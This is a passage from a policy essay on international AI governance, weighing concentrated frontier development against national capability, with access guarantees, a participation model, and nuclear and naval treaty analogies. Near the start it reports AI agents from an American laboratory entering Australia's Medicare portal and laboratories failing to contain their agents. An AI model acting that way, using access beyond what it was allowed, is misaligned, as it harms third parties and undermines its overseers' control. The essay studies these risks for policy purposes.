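The Australian case matters most for an international agreement. AI agents belonging to an American laboratory entered the online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australia bore the harm, although its government had no say over the developer. Keeping weights and chips in a few places would not have protected it, since an agent can reach any system connected to the internet. By contrast, an enrichment plant with poor safety mostly endangers people who live nearby, and their government can usually close it.

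Compute rules alone would not have prevented these incidents either. Agents can do this kind of damage while a developer runs or tests a finished model, and an inspector looking for prohibited training runs would have no reason to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to control training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem dangerous enough to need controls on their use. They add that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments must also control its use, which would require more intrusive inspection. The 2026 incidents were far from catastrophic, but they make it harder to assume that existing models are safe to leave running.

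Defenders of concentration can answer that spreading development would make things worse. If well-funded laboratories with specialist security staff could not contain their agents, fifty less experienced national teams would probably do no better, and more teams would mean more chances of failure. The laboratories were also competing, and Belfield expects a single allied project with a clear lead to have less reason to rush its testing. The incidents are evidence that having few developers is not enough, but nobody has tried a single project without rivals, so they don't show how one would behave.

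Concentration also makes a correction easier to spread. According to the news agency ANI, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Those two pledges cover a large part of frontier development. But the companies would still decide what the promise means, and neither is obliged to admit an evaluator from a country that its agents might harm.

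Belfield's partnership would have given Australia a little more than it had. He names Australia as a likely member, so its officials would probably have known about major training runs and could have asked how the project contained its agents, but they could not have stopped a test. An agreement that asks states to give up frontier development should give them more than a right to use the product. At a minimum, they would need prompt notice of incidents, compensation for damage and their own testers inside the laboratory. AISI already does some of this work for Britain, but it depends on the companies' goodwill, so Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from it.

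### Can a promise of access be credible?

Governments want to know that they will keep their access during a dispute with the supplier, which a contract with an American company can't guarantee. There are at least four ways to make a promise of access harder to break, and each gives the customer state something the supplier can't simply switch off.

Escrow is the most direct way to guarantee access. The developer would encrypt a copy of the weights and leave the file with several states. Secret sharing, a mathematical method, can split the key among trustees so that, for example, any three of five can rebuild it but two learn nothing about it. If the supplier cut off access in breach of the agreement, the trustees could release the model.

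The number of trustees needed to open the file determines how reliable and secure the escrow is. Suppose that after a cut-off each of five trustees has a 70 percent chance of releasing its share despite pressure from the supplier, and that thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing any one share. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the trustees as independent.

| Shares needed | Chance that the file opens after a cut-off | Yearly chance that thieves can open it |
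|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 97 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 84 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 4 of 5 | 53 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 17 percent | almost none |

Requiring three of five trustees to open the file is a weaker compromise than it looks, because the trustees are not really independent. Washington could put pressure on all of them at once, and an intelligence service able to steal from one might be able to steal from three. The file also goes out of date unless the developer deposits each new model, and a state needs enough chips to run what it receives. Escrow is a form of latency, like a stock of separated plutonium under seal. It leaves weights in few hands until the file opens, but then several governments have a frontier model permanently, in the middle of a crisis with the country that made it.

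Hosting a working copy abroad would be quicker to use. Belfield's licensed holders would already be running the model, so a cut-off would stop updates but not the existing service. The difficulty is deciding who controls the key to that copy. If the copy needs the developer's permission renewed every month, the developer can still switch it off. Without that requirement, the host state can keep using the model and may be able to copy it.

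A sealed copy with no expiry date would solve this in principle, because the host could run the model indefinitely without being able to read its weights. It would require a chip whose secrets a government could not extract even in its own laboratory. Relying on a 2024 study, Scher and colleagues estimate that chip controls able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and that estimate assumes the state fears being caught. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since the study appeared.

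A country that served its hospitals, schools and ministries from a local copy would also need hardware to run it, perhaps 100,000 H100s. That cluster would need the same inspections as any national cluster of its size, and it would also hold frontier weights. A future US administration could bring back the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which would have covered their storage in every country, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A government negotiating for a hosted copy would want protection against that.

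Multinational ownership would give states a share in the developer itself. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, one vote for each state, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks all of these risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects Washington to keep the final say. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid for different levels of access and the United States benefited most. That precedent is not reassuring, because the United States expelled Turkey, a paying partner, in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system.

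Belfield recalls an older and worse case, in which Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but had no part in its decisions. The United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. That broken promise of shared access led directly to a separate national programme in Britain, which the joint project had helped to train, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

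Shared ownership is more credible if each owner could do serious damage by leaving. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to back the world's best laboratory together. Neither could easily exclude the other from something both had built and staffed. Belfield rejects partnership with China because the risk of espionage would be too high. A laboratory owned by two powers would also do nothing to improve any other country's position. Among smaller states, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have leverage because the chip supply chain runs through them. Belfield suggests that excluded allies might combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian researchers in their own project. He calls this "very much a second-best alternative", but the threat of it might protect their access better than any contract,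 though countries such as Kenya or Peru could not make the same threat.

Compensation would spread the least capability. The supplier would deposit money with a neutral institution, which would pay any state that lost access without good cause. At $50 million a day, the 18 days of Washington's controls on Fable 5 would have cost $900 million for each state with such a guarantee. That is enough to make a government hesitate to cut off access over an unrelated dispute, while still allowing it to act in an emergency. But if a country's security agency lost its best tool, money wouldn't replace it in time. Congress would also have to commit the money in advance and put it where a later administration couldn't freeze it.

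After a 71-day cut-off, the compensation would match the whole budget of Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, and a government that had just lost access would probably spend it on a similar national system. But the government would need somebody willing to sell it chips. A guarantee might therefore be more useful if it promised chips instead of cash when access ends. The supplier would then have a strong reason to maintain access, since ending it would create the national cluster that the agreement was meant to avoid.

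A government choosing among these guarantees faces the same trade-off that nuclear buyers faced with shared plants and fuel banks. A promise is weak if the supplier can break it without penalty, but a guarantee that still works after the supplier cuts off access gives the recipient part of the capability. The least risky combination is probably compensation for short interruptions and escrow for long ones, with hosted copies only for models that would do limited harm if stolen.

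### Concentrated power

Whoever controls the only frontier project could use that power to favour its own companies, spy on users who have no other supplier, or help a government entrench itself at home. Belfield accepts that his proposed partnership would reduce the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and that a government could use advanced AI to undermine democracy.

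His main reply is that power is concentrating anyway. If training runs come to cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only a few companies and governments will be able to pay for them, so the choice is between different kinds of concentration. Using his own judgement, he ranks a corporate, a national and an allied project on seven properties. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, avoiding conflict and resistance to misuse. It comes second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. All three are Western projects, so he does not compare them with a world in which many states have inspected clusters.

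The cost-based reply is weaker now than when he wrote, because open-weight models already give users a substitute for the leaders' products. A project with first claim on the newest chips would probably widen the gap between leading and open-weight models. That wider gap would both improve safety and increase the project's power.

Allies might restrain the project from inside. Belfield argues that a leader could not easily hide a dangerous plan from several governments and companies, and that rivals would therefore have less reason to fear a surprise attack. He also proposes oversight by Congress and the courts. But most members would lose access if they left, while the cluster and the weights would stay in the United States. Their influence would depend on what they could withdraw, and a country that had contributed only money might be replaceable.

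The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would give nobody a superintelligent system, which removes the greatest prize. But the two governments on its council, the United States and China, would have extraordinary access to other countries' secrets, because the technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to both, including details of declared training runs. A South Korean company would be revealing its work to its two largest competitors, and its government would have no vote unless the council expanded. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that no agreement could work without those two countries and that a small council can act quickly.

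The 15-member version is fairer, but the permanent members of the Security Council would still have an advantage. They would need three elected members for a majority of the full council. Changing the training thresholds takes only a majority of those voting, with a quorum of ten, so if five elected members were absent, the permanent members would need one more vote. Fairer voting also makes the United States and China less likely to join, because the body could overrule them.

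Defenders of concentration also rightly point out that a national frontier model strengthens the government that owns it against its own citizens as well as against foreign powers. Spreading models among fifty states would balance those states against each other but would not make a dissident in any of them safer. Belfield ranks national projects worst for misuse partly for this reason. Guaranteeing access to universities, courts and opposition parties as well as to governments would help that dissident more, but none of the designs includes such a guarantee.

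### A single point of failure

Concentration also means that one accident, theft or decision could affect everyone. If every country's hospitals used the same model, a flaw in it would appear in all of them at once. Belfield worries that a single project might impose one approach to training and discourage others. A safer version would require the project to keep an older model running separately, so that users could switch to it if the newest one failed.

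A single site is also a target. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because other states could more easily watch or strike a concentrated cluster if its owner broke the agreement. But an enemy with no interest in the agreement could also strike it, which the Emirates fear could happen to their campus. Countries that relied on the site would then lose their service through no fault of their own.

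The project could spread its cluster over several member countries. Belfield mentions this option but prefers one location, since distributed sites are harder to secure and monitor. In one experiment he cites, distributed training of a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. If the same slowdown applied to a run that would take 29 days at one site, the run would take 49 to 67 days. That delay is acceptable for an agreement meant to discourage racing, and the extra weeks would also give inspectors more warning. The risk of theft is a stronger objection, since each additional site holding the weights is another target.

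Running the finished model at several sites would do more to guarantee access than training it at several, because users depend on the service, not the training run. The sites would have to be in different jurisdictions. Two American companies are not independent suppliers, because the US government can order both to stop, as it nearly did in June.

Belfield proposes chips that would not start a frontier training run until several governments had approved it with cryptographic signatures. The same method could reduce the political risk to foreign users if the servers needed several signatures to shut one out. Washington could still propose a suspension, but it would have to persuade, say, three of five members that the danger was real. This would take time in an emergency, so the rules could let any one member suspend access for 72 hours while the others examined its evidence. The country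 hosting the chips could still order the people running them to ignore the signatures. Such an order would be much less useful if there were several sites abroad, each able to continue without the others, but each site would need its own copy of the weights.

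## Which arrangement would last

Each way of making access more reliable requires the supplier to give something up, as each limit on training does for the other states. An agreement lasts only while its members think they are better off inside it than outside.

### When a state stays

Take a state that has given up frontier training in return for guaranteed access to other countries' models. It can compare two values:

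staying = value of access × chance that the supplier honours it − cost in autonomy

leaving = value of a national programme × its chance of success − penalties

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 100 points and giving up autonomy is a loss of 20. A national programme would also be worth 100 if it succeeded, but it has only a 40 percent chance of success and would bring penalties of 10, so leaving is worth 30. If the state is 90 percent sure of its access, staying is worth 70 and it stays. At 50 percent, both choices are worth 30, and below that the state leaves.

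Washington's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, about 5 percent of a year, which suggests that access is 95 percent reliable. But a government may need a model most during a dispute with the supplier. If half the value of access comes in ordinary times, when the supplier keeps its promise 98 percent of the time, and half in crises, when it does so 20 percent of the time, overall reliability is 59 percent. The state would still stay in the arrangement, but reliability would be only 9 percentage points above the level at which it would leave.

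That margin can disappear even if the supplier is as reliable as before, because training gets cheaper every year and a national programme becomes more likely to succeed. If its chance of success rises from 40 to 60 percent, leaving is worth 50 points, and the state will stay only if the supplier is at least 70 percent reliable.

The calculation so far leaves out safety, the purpose of the agreement. Suppose every state gains 50 points if the agreement holds. A state that leaves still benefits from the restraint of those that remain, so it loses only the safety that its own exit destroys. If a small state's exit makes collapse 2 percentage points more likely, the state loses 1 point by leaving, and the reliability it needs falls from 50 percent to 49. A state whose exit would certainly destroy the agreement would lose all 50 points, so it would stay even with no access.

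Shared safety therefore changes the result mainly for the largest powers. If one of them has a 90 percent chance of a successful programme, leaving is worth 80 points, while staying at 90 percent reliability is worth 70. It stays only if leaving would raise the chance of collapse by more than 20 percentage points. It must also believe in the danger, and the Stanford workshop found that large cross-border dangers were not central to most governments' thinking about sovereign AI. A government that expects the agreement to fail anyway has no safety to lose by leaving, so pessimism about the agreement can cause it to collapse.

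The same method can compare concentrated access with verified national capability. Suppose a state's own inspected cluster gives it only 80 points, because its models trail the frontier. The cluster is 95 percent reliable, because a supplier can refuse new chips but can't easily take back old ones. Inspection subtracts 15 points. The state's engineers and chips also raise a breakaway programme's chance of success to 60 percent.

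| | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated access, 90 percent reliable | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Concentrated access, 59 percent reliable | 39 | 30 | 9 |
| Verified national capability | 61 | 50 | 11 |

On these numbers, concentrated access would last better than national capability only if states think it is more than 61 percent reliable. A supplier can make national capability last better by threatening to end chip deliveries to any state that leaves the arrangement. If that raised the penalty for leaving from 10 points to 30, the margin would grow from 11 points to 31.

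### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 although its terms are openly unequal. Article IV promises peaceful technology to the members without the bomb, and the five nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*, and North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal.

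The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Some non-aligned governments, including Indonesia's, had wanted a series of fixed periods, which would have let members threaten not to renew if the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. They settled for stronger review conferences every five years, a list of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

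Many states without nuclear weapons feel that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. In *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), an essay collection from Pugwash, an international network of scientists, Cesar Jaramillo argues that states without nuclear weapons have kept their commitments while nuclear powers have reinterpreted theirs. He fears that the NPT will survive as an institution but lose its relevance.

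Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) last agreed on a final document at a review conference in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree for a third time. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward for a decision and called the failure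 "disastrous for this regime".

No state has left the NPT over a failed review conference. Since the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, these failures have had no legal effect on it, whereas a treaty that needed unanimous renewal every five years could have expired in 2015. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three failures came from a single regional dispute. That suggests the members disagreed more about Ukraine and the Middle East than about the treaty. But six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

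Making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent protected it but weakened the members that had traded away their right to refuse renewal. Renewal favored the supplier in the case of Japanese nuclear fuel reprocessing, where the United States had the most influence while it had to renew its consent every few years. In an AI agreement, short terms would help whichever side would lose less if it lapsed, which at present is the side that makes the chips.

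North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the participation model well. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule and were never finished. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had received little of the promised access, it already had material for a weapon, and it was so isolated that it had little to lose from further penalties. But North Korea was also breaking its own promises, which gave others a reason to stop keeping theirs.

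Counting only the states that left makes the treaty look more successful than it was, because Iraq and Libya pursued weapons while remaining members. A state that cheats in secret keeps its access. Suppose a secret programme has a 20 percent chance of producing something worth 100 points, and a state that inspectors catch loses the 70 points it had from staying and another 10 as a penalty. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below 25 percent. An agreement can keep every member for decades and still fail if its inspectors catch cheating less often than that.

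### The naval limits that Japan renounced

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 also gave its members unequal rights, and it lasted less than fifteen years. It limited the total weight of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The members agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for the stronger navies to attack Japan.

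Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American total, which they thought they needed to defeat a fleet crossing the Pacific, but they got 60 percent. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew Japan would accept that figure. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, agreed because the navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget and Japan could not win a building race against American industry.

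The treaty was due to run until at least the end of 1936, and a member could end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. By then, a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, had extended the limits to cruisers and smaller ships, and many Japanese officers saw it as another humiliation. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had accepted the London treaty, and Hamaguchi died the next year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the navy later forced out many of the admirals who had supported the limits.

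Japan's case for staying in the naval treaty was nearly as strong in 1934 as in 1922, because the United States could still outbuild it. In 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the American navy by about 70 percent. The main change was in who governed Japan and how much they resented a lower rank. In the participation model, lost autonomy now counted for more. If its weight rises from 20 points to more than 60, a state leaves even when its access is 90 percent reliable.

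This is also a weakness of the model, because anyone can explain an exit afterwards by assuming a higher autonomy cost. Nobody in 1922 could have known how Japanese officers would feel in 1934. The model is more useful for identifying what an agreement depends on than for predicting when it will end.

The naval treaty constrained Japan, which could build battleships and cared about its rank, whereas most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no bomb programme to give up. South Korea, the Emirates and especially China are closer to Japan's position in 1922, so an AI agreement that assigned each country a share of the world's chips would risk the same nationalist opposition. A limit on any training run above a threshold, wherever it took place, would give nationalist politicians less to object to, but it would still favour the countries that had already trained their models.

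### Other reasons why the nuclear treaty lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have been held together by collusion between great powers rather than by the exchange of restraint for access. Coe and Vaynman made the case for collusion in *The Journal of Politics* in 2015. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose power if the bomb spread, so they worked together to keep it from others, including their own allies.

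Several events support the view that collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty. In 1977 Soviet satellites found a site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa was preparing a nuclear test. Moscow told Washington, and Western pressure stopped the test. The United States also forced South Korea and Taiwan, both of which it protected, to give up weapons programmes. If this view is right, penalties mattered much more than access to civilian nuclear technology. That would also explain why so many members complained about Article IV, which covers this access, but stayed in the treaty.

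A simpler explanation is that most governments never wanted a bomb. If a national programme is worth 20 points instead of 100, leaving is worth minus 2, and a state stays as long as it thinks the promise of access is at least 18 percent reliable. Its membership is then weak evidence of whether the bargain is fair. American security guarantees had a similar effect on West Germany and Japan.

One way to distinguish these explanations is to look at what happens when the great powers stop cooperating. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, a veto that collusion between the great powers would have prevented. No member has left the treaty since, which is some evidence against the collusion account, but governments may take longer than two years to respond.

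If the nuclear treaty lasted because few states wanted a bomb, that gives little reason to expect an AI agreement to last. Many governments already want their own AI, which is useful every day in hospitals, offices and armies. A government has far more to gain from a successful AI programme than most states ever expected to gain from a bomb. An AI agreement would therefore need to offer more reliable access to the technology, or impose heavier penalties, than the nuclear treaty did.

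### Who must belong

An agreement on frontier training needs to include the states that could train a prohibited model and those that could supply the chips for one, but it can last without many others.

#### A core of the United States and China

The United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's AI compute. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team argues that its proposed halt could work if both joined, along with the places that control the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. The main bottlenecks it names are TSMC, which makes almost all advanced AI chips in a couple of plants; ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines those plants need; and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate the memory. A country outside the coalition would be unable to replace its chips as they wore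 out and became outdated.

The team recognises that researchers could still move to countries without restrictions, that companies there could undercut firms that pay for safety, and that members might secretly move work abroad. Its remedies include shared computing for members, import bans on AI services from non-members, and rules that forbid citizens of member states from helping with banned research anywhere. A state heading towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

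The proposal aims for at least as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That might not be enough, because the team believes a single careless project outside the agreement could cause a catastrophe. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear treaty, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The team could reply that chips are harder to make in secret than centrifuges, but this matters less as training becomes more efficient. The post says that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but that this would probably take many years. That is optimistic if the higher estimates of efficiency gains are right.

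The proposed exit rules are much stricter than the nuclear treaty's, which require only three months' notice and a statement of reasons. A state leaving the AI agreement would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters, and it would still face sanctions or sabotage if it raced for superintelligence. This would prevent an exit like North Korea's, but it would also make joining less attractive, since a government could never fully escape the limits it accepted. Nobody could impose these rules on the United States or China.

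Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement that includes China. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the terms, and they think China wants an agreement because it is behind and hopes to slow the United States down. They would instead have the United States deny its rivals chips, cloud access, software and talent, and press its allies to do the same.

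Their distrust has some basis, because an agreement that relied on good faith would reward the less scrupulous side. But they go too far in claiming that GPU-hours can't be inspected. Inspectors could detect a large run on declared chips, although they could not track copies of a model. Denial is similarly hard to enforce, as Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence shows. They cite Singapore's fraud charges over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese bodies seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the supply bottlenecks have a half-life of five to ten years. On those estimates, Washington would have between a quarter and a half of its present leverage after ten years. If it wants an agreement, it has reason to negotiate while that leverage is high.

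#### A coalition that grows

A few willing states could instead start an agreement and penalize others for staying out. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett showed that if members can't punish outsiders, environmental treaties tend either to attract few members or to ask little of them, because outsiders benefit without joining. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, avoided this problem by restricting members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled, and every UN member state eventually joined.

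The participation model shows how such a coalition could grow large enough to draw in a reluctant state. Suppose each member makes staying outside worth one point less by closing its market to outsiders' AI services. A state that thinks the promise of access is only 40 percent reliable gets 20 points from joining and 40 points, minus one per member, from staying outside. It would refuse to join a coalition of ten, be indifferent at twenty, and join one of thirty. In reality the size of members' markets would matter more than their number.

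PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets depend on independent audits and pre-release safety tests. This could influence American companies that want European and Asian customers. It would do less to stop a government from training a model for its own army, or a developer from giving its model away. Coalition members would also need to go without the best models if a company refused the terms, which is hard for governments that fear being cut off.

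#### A narrow core with national freedom below it

Stauffacher would include more countries and require less of each. His model is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other rules to each country. For AI, he proposes binding rules only for loss of control and for biological, cyber or military misuse, and only for systems above a compute and capability threshold. Below that, governments and developers would cooperate voluntarily on testing, documentation and incident reports. States would keep full control of everything else, including deployment rules, data and industrial policy.

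He wants the same bargain to include access, through help with adapting open models, public funding for them, and shared regional computing. The binding rules would apply to systems based on what they can do, so they would treat American, Chinese and European developers alike, which should make the rules easier for rivals to accept.

In the participation model, this proposal works by letting states give up less autonomy. A state that gives up 5 points instead of 20 stays as long as access is at least 35 percent reliable. Most sovereign AI projects could continue unchanged, and few governments would need to see inspectors as a threat.

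The core would be hard to keep narrow as training becomes more efficient. Even at the lowest estimate of efficiency gains, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, if lowered to keep pace, would cover runs the size of South Korea's A.X K1 in about three and a half years. The rules would then affect governments that had joined because they expected not to be affected. The banking comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the Basel Committee's standards are not legally binding. National regulators write them into their own rules, sometimes late or with changes, so the precedent supports voluntary coordination better than a binding treaty.

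Stauffacher's core could still be built on a US-Chinese agreement, since the two proposals differ mainly in scope. The two governments could restrict frontier training and inspect each other, while other states kept their smaller clusters and joined when the threshold came near them. This would bring in the necessary members first, but other states would be left waiting for rules they had not written, much as the drafters of 1967 left them.

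### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments have talked about AI controls more seriously this year, but no negotiation on a binding limit is under way. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by representatives of 20 states and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

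The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. Of the five places that dominate the chip supply chain, only the Netherlands signed. The statement is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). PYMNTS reported that more than 30 leaders had endorsed it by late October.

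Some of the signatories are also seeking sovereign AI. The Emirates are building the largest national cluster, and Finland, Estonia and Latvia are bidding together for an EU gigafactory. Their signatures are modest evidence that a government can want both its own computing and international verification. But signing required no sacrifice, and nobody has yet asked them to admit an inspector.

Britain did not join the statement but promised to lead towards a global agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the commitment at the UN General Assembly and that AI will be prominent when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

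The United States and China are holding their own talks on AI. In late September they agreed to what the Trump administration calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a channel for reporting incidents as part of the same deal. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control.

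Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

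Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An incident channel would be useful after another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but neither government has offered to limit its own training or let the other check it.

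The next large meeting is the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, in charge of it and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Invitations will go mainly to ministers responsible for AI. cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, favours minimal regulation and wants to attract AI companies to Switzerland and make progress on international cooperation.

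Swiss members of parliament from every group in the lower house have asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to seek verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), however, reported that Rösti's goal is a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later. The Emirates will host the 2028 summit, and by then the first stage of Stargate UAE should be running. An invitation to inspect it would be stronger evidence that a state with a large cluster will accept international checks than any declaration would be.
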